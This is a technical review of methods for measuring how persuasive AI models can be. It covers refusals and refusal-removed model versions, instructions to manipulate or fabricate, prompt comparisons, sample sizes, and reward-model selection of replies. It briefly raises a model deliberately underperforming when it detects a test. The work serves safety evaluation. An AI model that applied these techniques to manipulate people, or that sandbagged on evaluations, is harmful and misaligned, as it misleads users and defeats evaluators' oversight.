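Refusals can distort comparisons between outcomes as well. Participants in Study 4 also wrote mock social media posts about their conspiracy theory and said how likely they would be to share them. In the conversations where the model followed instructions, arguing against a theory moved these posts about three times as far as arguing for one. Across all conversations, the ratio was 28. The ratio of 28 describes the models as released, averaged over all four, while the ratio of three is closer to what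 they can do when they follow instructions.

### Manipulative tactics and their results

A model may follow instructions to persuade but not instructions to manipulate, so evaluators sometimes also count how often it uses manipulative tactics. Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind show why that count can't replace measuring results. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three tasks and three countries, comparing Gemini 3 Pro instructed to manipulate, the same model given only a hidden goal, and a set of information cards.

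The table shows the share of people who changed in the direction the model or the cards favored. "Strengthened" means someone who already leaned that way, or was neutral, moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. "Reversed" means someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
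| Policy: view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: view reversed | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: preference reversed | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
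| Health: preference reversed | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Telling the model to manipulate made a statistically significant difference in three of the 12 rows: strengthened preferences in finance, and both measures of opinion in health. It made no detectable difference to any of the six actions. Each opinion percentage is based on roughly 500 to 700 people, so the experiment could have missed a difference of about 5 points. But on public policy, where manipulative replies more than tripled, it would have detected a proportionate difference in opinions.

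How often a model manipulates is therefore a poor predictor of how well it persuades, at least in this experiment. The count of manipulative tactics may also be inaccurate, because the automated judge that produced it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on deliberately difficult ones. Results from one country also don't reliably apply to another. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

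In the health task, the model may have held back without refusing. Participants rated the version with only a hidden goal as less knowledgeable and less helpful than the version told to manipulate, and it reversed fewer preferences (41% against 55%). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the model stick closely to the text of its instructions, making the conversation dull and repetitive. If so, the more forceful instructions recovered some of the lost persuasiveness. But the hidden-goal version was also the only one told not to deceive, and the researchers counted tactics only in the policy task, so they can't say which difference was responsible.

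### When removing refusals changes the result

Versions of some models with their refusals removed exist, and comparing one with the original is the most direct way to see what the refusals were hiding. This takes effort and carries risks of its own, so it helps to estimate beforehand how much it could matter. From the earlier formula, the most that full compliance can add is

gain = (1 − a) × (effect when the model tries − effect when it doesn't)

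For the standard GPT-4o in Study 2, 1 − a was 3%. If its attempts raised belief by about 12 points and its non-attempts lowered it by 14, as they did in Study 3, full compliance would add about 0.8 points. That is too small for an experiment of this size to detect, and it is consistent with the small difference between Studies 1 and 2. For GPT-5.2, 1 − a was 79%. If it could promote conspiracy theories as well as the other three models in Study 4, full compliance would raise its result from −14 to somewhere between 16 and 23. That range is a guess based on other models, but it shows that the released model's score is a poor estimate of the maximum.

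The estimate assumes that the model argues equally well whenever it tries, and Study 3 shows that this assumption can fail. Researchers can check for this by having the same model argue the opposite side of the same issues, where it has no reason to hold back. GPT-4o argued both sides about equally well in Studies 1 and 2 but was much better at debunking in Study 3. A gap like that can come from restraint or from one side having better arguments, so it justifies further investigation but doesn't measure hidden ability. A model might also underperform on purpose when it detects a test, and counting attempts or removing refusals would not reliably expose that.

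Kowal and colleagues warn that removing refusals may also change a model's style and the quality of its replies, which could make it argue less well. They report that the version they used avoids this. The debunking groups in the conspiracy experiments offer some independent support, since both versions of GPT-4o were willing to debunk and did so about equally well (12.1 and 12.9 points). But the version without safeguards wrote only about 820 words per conversation, compared with 1,250 for the standard one, and made more false claims even when debunking. An evaluator should test both versions on a topic that neither refuses before interpreting a difference on a topic that one of them refuses.

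After a refusal, a lone user who can't alter the model can start again, reword the request or switch to a model that refuses less often. A test that imitates this user should allow retries. If a model refuses half the time, retrying takes the user a few seconds, but an experiment without retries would measure only half the effect. If the model refuses a topic every time, though, the refusal is a real obstacle until someone finds a way around it.

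Removing GPT-4o's refusals raised the rate at which it attempted persuasion from 69% to 98%, averaged over five of the most harmful topics. Nobody knows how many people those additional attempts would persuade, and researchers can't ethically run the experiment to find out.

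## Comparing prompts and the amount of information a model gives

Once a model is trying to persuade, how it argues is the easiest thing to change. Finding the best prompt takes far more work than writing one, because the differences between prompts are small compared with the differences between people. A prompt that works well for one model can also make another less persuasive.

### Eight strategies on the same issues

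Hackenburg and colleagues tested these eight prompts in the *Science* study.

| Prompt | How the model is supposed to argue |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Persuade, with no strategy given |
| Information | Present a large amount of evidence |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to values the person already holds |
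| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before arguing |
| Debate | Use rhetorical techniques found in UK parliamentary debates |
| Mixed | Use any of the other strategies, or none |

The information prompt did best, with an effect of 10.60 pp, 27% larger than the plain instruction's 8.34 pp. In a direct comparison, the difference was 2.29 pp (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75). The second-best prompt beat the plain instruction by 1.37 pp (0.92 to 1.81), while moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the plain instruction.

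A gain of 2.29 pp is large for a few sentences of text. The trend Hackenburg and colleagues fitted across models predicts a gain of only 1.59 pp from training a model with ten times as much computing power.

The poor results for the psychological strategies don't show that those strategies are weak in general. Deep canvassing comes from door-to-door campaigning, where a person listens at length before making a case. In a conversation of about seven turns, a chatbot that spends the first few asking questions has less room to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that people may find an AI less empathic than a human. Storytelling calls for personal experience, which a model doesn't have. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect a model's output, so a better-written storytelling prompt might have been more persuasive.

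The mixed prompt allowed the model to use information at any point, but it was less persuasive than telling the model to use information. So the models did not reliably find the best strategy on their own, and an evaluator can't skip comparing prompts by telling a model to use whatever works. The ranking of strategies also depends on the outcome measured, since information came last of eight strategies at getting people to sign petitions.

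### The best prompt depends on the model

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested whether the advantage of the information prompt held for newer models. They ran two experiments, in August and November 2025, with 19,145 people in total. The issues were raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college. Each chatbot received either a plain instruction to persuade or an information prompt. The first experiment used the same information prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues.

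The outcome was whether a person ended up on the model's side of the issue. A percentage point here means one person in 100, so these effects are not comparable with effects measured on a 0–100 scale.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
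| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

Averaged over all the models, the information prompt had no advantage. With GPT-5, it cut the persuasive effect almost in half. In November, GPT-5 was the least persuasive of the four models with the information prompt and the most persuasive with the plain instruction, so an evaluator who used only one of them would have ranked it last or first depending on the choice. Refusals can't explain the reversal, because the models complied in practically every conversation.

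The evidence that the prompt made the two GPT models less persuasive is stronger than the evidence that it made Claude and Grok more persuasive. In August, only the drop for GPT-4.1 was clearly larger than chance would produce, judging by the standard errors Chen and colleagues report. The November estimates are less precise, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points, because they allow the effect to vary between issues and between the two sides of each issue. The gains of about 3 points for Claude and Grok could easily be noise.

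You can't tell which prompt will suit a model from the company that made it. In the *Science* study, the information prompt increased the persuasiveness of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 release of GPT-4o more than that of the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Within months, the same prompt made OpenAI's newer models less persuasive. The choice of issues may explain part of the difference, since Chen and colleagues used two well-known issues and Hackenburg and colleagues used 707, many of which people had probably never thought about. But the issues can't explain all of it, because the GPT models did worse than the other models on the same two issues.

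To look for a reason, Chen and colleagues had one model propose features that might separate persuasive conversations from unpersuasive ones, and another rate 4,790 conversations on ten such features from 1 to 5. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 was unusually likely to suggest concrete actions, such as calling a state representative. Each extra point on this feature was associated with 0.38 points more opinion change on a five-point scale. The information prompt increased the use of named sources and numbers in every model, but this feature had no detectable relationship with opinion change (0.007 points, 95% confidence interval −0.013 to 0.026).

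These relationships are only correlations. A model is more likely to suggest an action, such as calling a representative, once the person has started to agree, so the suggestion may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. Testing this would require randomly assigning some conversations to include such suggestions.

The differences between models may also arise because a plain instruction to be persuasive already changes each model's behavior differently. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) reports an audit of the techniques that models use in everyday conversations. When told to be persuasive, the models used logical appeals in 77.4% of conversations, 8.4 percentage points more than without the instruction. In every model except Qwen3, at least one technique became more common by over 20 percentage points. The audit counted techniques and did not measure whether they worked. But if the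 plain instruction already makes a model argue well, an information prompt may replace an effective approach with a less effective one.

An evaluator therefore has to compare prompts separately for each model, and again for each new version. Every comparison should include the plain instruction, because it is the natural baseline and was the best prompt for GPT-5.

### Whether more claims persuade more people

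Hackenburg and colleagues think their information prompt worked because it made the models give more information. To test this, they had GPT-4o pick out every fact-checkable claim the models made, 466,769 in all. The number of these claims in a conversation is its information density. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87).

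Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30 percentage point increase in the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but the interval was wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

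A second analysis covered every combination of model, prompt, training and personalization in the study. It had three steps:

1. Predict the average number of claims in each condition from its features.
2. Measure how much these predictions improve a forecast of people's final opinions, compared with a forecast based on their initial opinions and which study they were in.
3. Compare that improvement with the improvement from a model that predicts opinion change in each condition directly.

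If R² is the share of variation in final opinions that a forecast accounts for, then

share explained by claims = (R² with claims − R² baseline) / (R² best − R² baseline)

The share was 44% across all conditions and 75% for models that had gone through their developers' own post-training. Both figures are shares of the differences in persuasion between conditions. Most of the variation in how much people's views change is between individuals in the same condition, which the 44% doesn't measure. The 44% also doesn't mean that claims caused 44% of the persuasion.

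Random assignment in the *Science* study supports the conclusion that, on average, the information prompt made the models more persuasive and made them state more claims. The study can't show that the additional claims caused the increase in persuasion, because it didn't randomly assign the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also change the length, tone and structure of replies, any of which could affect persuasion.

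Two other results suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. Using a reward model to choose among replies made the Llama models 2.32 pp more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, the added claims would account for about 0.35 pp, or 15% of the gain. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the information prompt made GPT-5 use more sources and numbers but also made it much less persuasive.

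Evaluators therefore can't rely on information density to choose which prompts to test on people. An evaluator could easily generate sample conversations with dozens of prompts, count the claims, and test only the most information-dense prompts. This would probably have found the best prompt for the March 2025 GPT-4o, but for GPT-5 it would have favored a prompt with about half the effect of the plain instruction.

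It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. In their 2026 paper on expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues list several possibilities. Each claim may add a little. A longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. These explanations have different consequences for how persuasive a model can be made. If most people respond to one well-chosen argument, a model that could identify that argument might persuade them with far fewer claims.

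### Limiting the length and speed of replies

AI with only the information prompt had an average effect of 13.9 percentage points in the first two of the 2026 experiments with human persuaders, who included laypeople and elite debaters.

That is well above the 10.60 pp the same strategy achieved in the *Science* study, but better models are only one possible reason. The earlier average included some very small models. The 2026 conversations were also longer, with a median of 14 minutes compared with an average of 9. They covered only ten issues, which the debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them well. Prompting might also be able to achieve more than 13.9 pp, because Hackenburg and colleagues tried no other prompt on opinions. If some of their models respond to the information prompt as GPT-5 did, a plain instruction would have worked better with those models.

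In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a version of the AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day. If E is the length they wanted on average, p is the share of the data already collected, and M is the average length so far, then the next target is

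(E − pM) / (1 − p)

Suppose the goal is an average of 51 words per message, and the first 40% of the data averages 60. The next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. The method controls only the average, so individual messages could still be much longer or shorter.

| | Unrestricted AI | Restricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 |
| Wait for a reply | under 1 second | 92 seconds |
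| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 |

The restrictions reduced the persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), roughly 30% of the total. This made the AI only as persuasive as debaters who had spent about eight hours studying how it had beaten them. The restricted conversations had as many turns as the others, so people leaving early did not cause the reduction.

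Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the restrictions at random, so the 4.2 pp is a causal effect of the restrictions as a whole. They interpret it mainly as an effect of giving less information. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned support this, as each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. But people also felt less understood (−6.8 points), enjoyed the conversation less (−6.4) and rated the AI as more human-like (+7.5). A wait of a minute and a half also gives people time to think of objections. Any of these changes could have affected persuasion.

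The effect per claim also differs between the studies. When the AI made about 25 fewer claims, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, or 0.17 points per claim, a little over half the 0.30 points in the *Science* study. Each additional claim may add less than the one before, and the 2026 analysis uses a logarithmic scale that fits this pattern, with each doubling of claims counting equally. On that scale, the number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 human and AI conditions.

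The number of claims alone doesn't explain how persuasive the debaters were. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better arguments or responded better to what people said. These advantages would be easy to miss in comparisons where the AI makes eight times as many claims as they do.

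Evaluators may limit reply length to save money or keep a chat window readable. Given this result, such a limit could lower the measured maximum persuasiveness by several points. That would be a serious error unless the imagined actor faces the same limit, as a model posing as a human would.

A word limit might also change which prompt is most persuasive. A 50-word message has little room for a list of facts, so a strategy that does worse than others in long replies could do better than them in short ones. No published comparison has tested this, so the safest approach is to choose the prompt under the same limits as the final test. To separate the effects of length and delay, researchers could randomly assign people to long or short replies and, independently, to fast or slow ones.

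### The cost in accuracy

In the *Science* study, the information prompt made the most persuasive models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. The model's ratings correlated with those of the professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84).

| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
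|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 release | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4.5's accuracy differed by 12 to 16 percentage points between the two studies, even with the same type of prompt. The drop caused by the information prompt is therefore easier to trust than any individual accuracy figure.

The percentages don't show how much the number of claims grew. If the March 2025 GPT-4o made 25 claims with the information prompt, about 15 or 16 were accurate and 9 or 10 were inaccurate. If it made 10 claims with another prompt, about 8 were accurate and 2 were inaccurate. People who talked with the information-prompted model heard roughly twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

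The false claims may have helped to persuade people, or they may be a side effect of asking a model for more facts than it can reliably supply. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1-405B, to use fabricated information. This did not make it more persuasive than the ordinary information prompt did. The estimated change was −0.73 pp (p = 0.157), which implies a 95% confidence interval of about −1.7 to 0.3 pp, so a large gain is unlikely.

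However, the instruction to fabricate increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Telling this model to fabricate didn't help in this experiment, but we can infer little from that about what would happen if a model fabricated most of its evidence. The experiment also used ordinary political issues, on which both sides can usually find true evidence. False claims could matter more on issues where such evidence is scarce. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o was far less effective at promoting a theory when it had to be truthful.

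Other evidence also suggests that false claims persuade about as well as true ones. In the *Science* study, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (89% of the variation compared with 75%). People also seemed unable to tell false claims from true ones, as the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

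An actor who doesn't care about the truth therefore loses little persuasive power by ignoring it. For a charity or public health agency that must avoid spreading false claims, the relevant maximum is how persuasive a model can be while following a rule about accuracy, which may be lower than the maximum without one. Reporting accuracy next to the persuasive effect lets readers judge both cases. It may also show that two prompts with nearly the same effect differ greatly in how often they mislead people.

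### How many people it takes to compare two prompts

Comparing two prompts doesn't require a control group, because the control group's average would cancel out. But it does require many people. For a conventional test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people per prompt is about

n = 15.7 × variance / difference²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation of people's final ratings, so a standard deviation of 20 points gives a variance of 400. Detecting a difference of 1 pp takes 15.7 × 400 = 6,280 people per prompt.

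Adjusting for people's initial ratings removes much of the variation between people. The standard errors in the *Science* study imply a remaining standard deviation of about 15.5 points, so 20 points is a cautious assumption for a similar experiment.

| Difference to detect | People per prompt, standard deviation 20 | People per prompt, standard deviation 15.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.29 pp (information against plain instruction) | 1,200 | 720 |
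| 1 pp | 6,280 | 3,770 |
| 0.92 pp (information against the second-best prompt) | 7,420 | 4,460 |
| 0.5 pp | 25,120 | 15,090 |

Halving the difference an experiment needs to detect quadruples the number of people it requires. With 200 people per prompt and a standard deviation of 20, an experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5.6 percentage points or more. That is more than twice the advantage of the information prompt, so an experiment of this size is of little use for choosing between reasonable prompts.

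Testing eight prompts with 6,280 people each would take about 50,000 conversations and cost roughly £150,000, if each person is paid £12 an hour for 15 minutes. Comparing every prompt with every other would take roughly twice as many people, because the results would need a standard correction for making 28 comparisons.

Finding out whether a prompt suits one model better than another takes even more people, because the evaluator has to estimate the prompt's advantage in each model and then compare two noisy estimates. Detecting a 1 pp difference between the advantages takes four times as many people in total as detecting a 1 pp advantage in a single model. This is one reason to treat small differences between models cautiously, including the gains for Claude and Grok in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

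### Searching for a good prompt with fewer people

An adaptive search saves money by assigning fewer people to prompts that are doing badly. For example, an evaluator could start with 16 prompts and 400 conversations for each, drop the worse half, double the number of conversations per remaining prompt, and repeat until one is left. Each of the four rounds takes 6,400 conversations, so the whole search takes 25,600. Giving all 16 prompts 6,280 conversations each would take about 100,000.

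The search needs less data partly because it accepts more mistakes. If one prompt is 2.29 pp better than 15 equally good rivals and the standard deviation is 20, it has about a 1 in 70 chance of landing in the bottom half in the first round. If it is only 1 pp better, the chance is about 1 in 6, but discarding it would reduce the effect by at most 1 pp. For an evaluator who wants the largest effect, a search that reliably discards bad prompts can therefore be good enough even if it often confuses the best with the second best.

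Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar method to find persuasive people. Before their 2026 experiments, 1,154 paid participants competed in a four-round tournament to persuade 2,634 others, and the most persuasive advanced after each round. The competitors averaged about eight conversations each, too few to measure individual skill well. But in the main experiment, the top performers had an effect of 7.2 pp, compared with 4.7 pp for randomly chosen people. Some of this difference may come from practice and better pay, which don't apply to prompts.

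An adaptive search is more reliable if every round includes the plain instruction. People who take part on a Monday morning may differ from those who take part on a Saturday, and comparing each prompt with plain-instruction conversations from the same days keeps a prompt from looking better just because of when it ran. Measuring the winning prompt again with new participants also makes the search more reliable, because it avoids the winner's curse.

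At £3 per conversation, the example search costs about £77,000 for one model. An evaluator with several models to test could run the full search on one and try only the finalists on the rest. The finalists should include different strategies as well as the plain instruction. If an evaluator had searched with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and carried over only the winning information prompt, they would have recorded 11.0 points for GPT-5, even though the plain instruction reached 20.4.

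## Choosing the most persuasive reply with a reward model

A model can write many different replies from the same prompt and conversation, and some will be more persuasive than others. Best-of-k selection generates k candidate replies, scores them with a reward model, and sends only the highest-scoring one. The persuading model doesn't change, so the method also works with closed models that outsiders can't retrain.

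### Training the reward model and using it live

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues made a reward model by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first of their three experiments. They cut each conversation into partial versions containing the first turn, the first two turns, and so on. GPT-4o learned to predict from each partial version how persuasive the whole conversation would be. It also learned to predict related things, such as what the participant would write next, which helped prevent it from fitting the training examples too closely. About half of the conversations came with information about the participant.

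In the second and third experiments, the reward model ran during the conversations. After each message from a participant, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third. It sent about seven messages per conversation, so in the third experiment it wrote around 140 candidates per conversation.

Data like this makes it hard to learn which replies persuade. Each conversation shows how one person reacted to one series of replies, but not how they would have reacted to another. Opinions also change for many reasons unrelated to what the AI wrote. Suppose one reply is on average 3 pp more persuasive than another, and individual results have a standard deviation of 15.5 points, as in the *Science* study. If each reply goes to a different person, the more persuasive one will produce the better result only about 55% of the time.

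This also makes it hard to judge a reward model by how well it predicts people's final opinions. It could do well by identifying who is easy to persuade, which doesn't help it choose between replies to the same person. The best test is whether people who receive the chosen replies change their minds more than people who don't receive them.

### Results for open and commercial models

Hackenburg and colleagues ran that test by randomly assigning people to versions of each model with and without the reward model.

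| Model | Without reward model | With reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (second study) | 5.93 pp | 8.97 pp | +3.04 |
| Llama-3.1-405B (second study) | 7.64 pp | 9.76 pp | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 (second study) | 8.38 pp | 8.09 pp | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (second study) | 8.55 pp | 8.40 pp | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 (second study) | 11.44 pp | 11.50 pp | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (third study) | 8.62 pp | 8.89 pp | +0.27 |
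| Grok-3 (third study) | 9.05 pp | 9.66 pp | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 (third study) | 10.51 pp | 11.78 pp | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 (third study) | 11.76 pp | 12.74 pp | +0.98 |

On the open Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 pp on average (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75). This average includes versions that the researchers had also trained to imitate persuasive conversations. On the commercial models, which OpenAI and xAI had post-trained, the reward model made no detectable difference in the second study (−0.08 pp, −1.05 to 0.88) and a small one in the third (+0.80 pp, 0.33 to 1.26). The two results are compatible, because the third study had more than four times as many conversations with commercial models, so its estimate was much more precise. Combining them gives a gain of 0.63 pp (0.21 to 1.05).

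Post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, according to the paper's abstract. That figure is for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of these models and the least persuasive to begin with. The gain was 28% for Llama-3.1-405B and about 6% on average for the commercial models. The 51% figure may also be somewhat too high because it is the largest of nine differences and so subject to the winner's curse.

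Llama-3.1-8B matched the August 2024 release of GPT-4o with help from a version of GPT-4o, which scored every candidate reply. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether a small open reward model would choose as well. This matters a lot to a group that doesn't want to depend on a company that could cut off its access.

Selection also reduced the share of accurate claims made by the Llama models by 2.22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 3.13), while the commercial models showed no detectable change. The researchers had trained the reward model to predict persuasion, not accuracy, so a false claim lowered a reply's score only if it made the reply seem less persuasive.

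Some people left before answering the final questions. In the second study, 4.1% of those who talked with a commercial model left when the reward model was choosing its replies, compared with 2.8% when it wasn't. If the chosen replies drove away the people they annoyed, selection would look more persuasive than it was. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this by assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion. The estimated gain fell only slightly, from 2.32 to 2.22 pp for the Llama models and from 0.80 to 0.74 pp for the commercial models in the third study.

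### The expected gain from choosing one reply

A short formula shows what the gain depends on:

expected gain = r × s × m(k)

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, or how much they differ in persuasiveness, and r is the correlation between the reward model's scores and those true effects. The last term, m(k), is the average of the highest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

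The reasoning has three steps:

1. The winning candidate's score is, on average, m(k) standard deviations above the mean score.
2. Because the scores are imperfect, its true effect is only r × m(k) standard deviations above the mean effect.
3. Multiplying by s converts this into percentage points.

The table uses assumed values of r = 0.3 and s = 3 pp.

| Candidates (k) | m(k) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
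| 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 pp |
| 12 | 1.63 | 1.5 pp |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.7 pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.3 pp |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.9 pp |

The first few candidates matter most. Going from 12 to 100 candidates adds only 0.8 pp, the same improvement as keeping 12 and raising r from 0.3 to about 0.46. Going from 12 to 20 should raise the gain by only about 15%, so it can't explain much of the difference between the second and third studies.

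A reward model's own scores can greatly exaggerate the gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case in which a score is the true value plus random noise. Then

true gain = gain in score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

The fraction equals r², which is 0.09 when r is 0.3. In the example with 12 candidates, the winning reply would score about 16 pp above average, but its true effect would be only 1.5 pp above average. A reward model that has learned to allow for noise would give less extreme scores, but evaluators can't assume that it has learned this, so they should report the gain measured in people.

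### Why gains at successive turns do not simply add up

Selecting replies throughout the conversation added only 2.32 pp to the Llama models' persuasive effect, which was 7.3 pp for the whole conversation without selection. If choosing each of seven replies added 1.5 pp, the total gain would be about 10 pp.

One reason is that a strong argument chosen for the second turn may be one the model would have made in the fourth turn anyway, so the person only hears it sooner. Once people mostly agree, their views also can't shift as much further. And the reward model's errors are likely to repeat instead of averaging out over the conversation. If it overrates statistics, for example, it will do so at every turn.

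The assumed spread of 3 pp is probably also too large for a single reply. An effect of 7.3 pp over seven replies averages about 1 pp per reply, so with a spread of 3 pp, many replies would push people away from the model's position. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the gain changes with k than for predicting the total gain from a conversation.

Researchers could find out which turns matter by using the reward model for only the first reply with some people, only the last few with others, and every reply with a third group. If most of the gain came from the first reply, an evaluator could use nearly all of the available compute on it.

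### Why commercial models gained less

If we treat the conversation as a single choice, dividing the measured gain by m(k) gives r × s. This is 2.32 / 1.63, or about 1.4 pp, for the Llama models and 0.80 / 1.87, or about 0.4 pp, for the commercial models in the third study. So either the commercial models' replies differed less in persuasiveness (a smaller s), or the reward model ranked them less accurately (a smaller r).

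Hackenburg and colleagues suggest the first explanation, that developers' post-training may make a model's replies more consistent and so leave the reward model less to choose from. They refer to a comparison of how much the reward model's scores varied for each persuading model. But scores can vary less than the replies' true effects, because a reward model that can't distinguish a good reply from an excellent one will give them similar scores even if people would react to them very differently.

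The results for individual models are evidence against another possible explanation, that the reward model was less reliable on models it hadn't seen in training. The August 2024 release of GPT-4o supplied more of the training conversations than any other model, yet it gained almost nothing in either study. GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, which supplied none, had the largest gains of any commercial models in the third study.

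Another possibility is that better models have less to gain from selection. Gao and colleagues found this when they used the same reward model to choose replies from a smaller and a larger language model, although they measured general reply quality, not persuasion. In the *Science* study, however, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-3.5 were about equally persuasive before selection, and only Llama benefited from it. In the third study, the two most persuasive models also gained the most.

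The gains for individual commercial models are uncertain by about a percentage point or more in either direction, so these comparisons favor the explanation that the replies are less varied over the alternatives, but don't prove it. A direct test would have a commercial model build each candidate reply around a different main argument. If selection then added much more, too little variety was the problem; otherwise, the reward model probably couldn't score the better replies higher.

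### Whether choosing across prompts would do better

Hackenburg and colleagues call their result a likely lower bound because all the candidates in a conversation came from the same one of the eight prompts. But the differences between the prompts suggest that the extra variety from mixing them might not help much. The eight average effects have a standard deviation of only about 1.2 pp. Consider a simple case in which the system chooses once per conversation, and replies written under the same prompt have a standard deviation of 3 pp. Mixing all eight prompts raises the total to

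√(3² + 1.2²) ≈ 3.2 pp

With r = 0.3 and 12 candidates, the expected gain rises from 1.5 to 1.6 pp.

Mixing the prompts could make the system less persuasive than using the information prompt alone. That prompt was about 2 pp more persuasive than the average of all eight, and choosing among replies written under it would add 1.5 pp, for a total of 3.5 pp over the average prompt without selection. Choosing among replies from all eight would add only 1.6 pp to that baseline, because most candidates would come from weaker prompts and the reward model often fails to pick the best.

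Choosing across prompts could do better than this if the best strategy depends on the person or the moment and the reward model can identify which one fits. The averages can't show whether this is true. An evaluator could test it by comparing three groups: the best prompt without selection, selection within the best prompt, and selection across all the prompts. The comparison between the last two matters most, because an actor who wants the largest effect would already be using the best prompt.

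### When more selection makes replies worse

If the reward model is imperfect, generating more candidates can eventually make the chosen reply less persuasive. This is called over-optimization, and it happens when a system selects so strongly for a high score that the score is no longer a good guide to what it was meant to measure.

Measuring this in people would take a huge number of participants, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a large reward model. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to judge 100,000 pairs of replies. They then trained smaller reward models on those judgments, had the smaller ones choose among up to 60,000 candidates, and checked how good the chosen replies really were. True quality first rose with the number of candidates and then fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept rising. A simple curve fitted the results:

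true gain = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln k − (k − 1)/k)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the gain peaks at d = α/2β. Because d depends on the logarithm of k, it grows slowly, from 1.25 for 12 candidates to 1.43 for 20, 1.90 for 100 and 3.16 for 60,000. If the gain peaked at 1,000 candidates, 12 candidates would give about 77% of the largest possible gain and 20 would give about 83%. Using 60,000 candidates would give a smaller gain than using 100.

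The earlier formula, r × s × m(k), can't produce this fall because m(k) always rises as k grows. Gao and colleagues point out that simple random noise would only slow the improvement, so a fall requires another kind of error. For example, a reward model might badly overrate a few unusual replies. Such a reply is unlikely to be among 12 candidates but much more likely to be among 10,000, where it would get the highest score.

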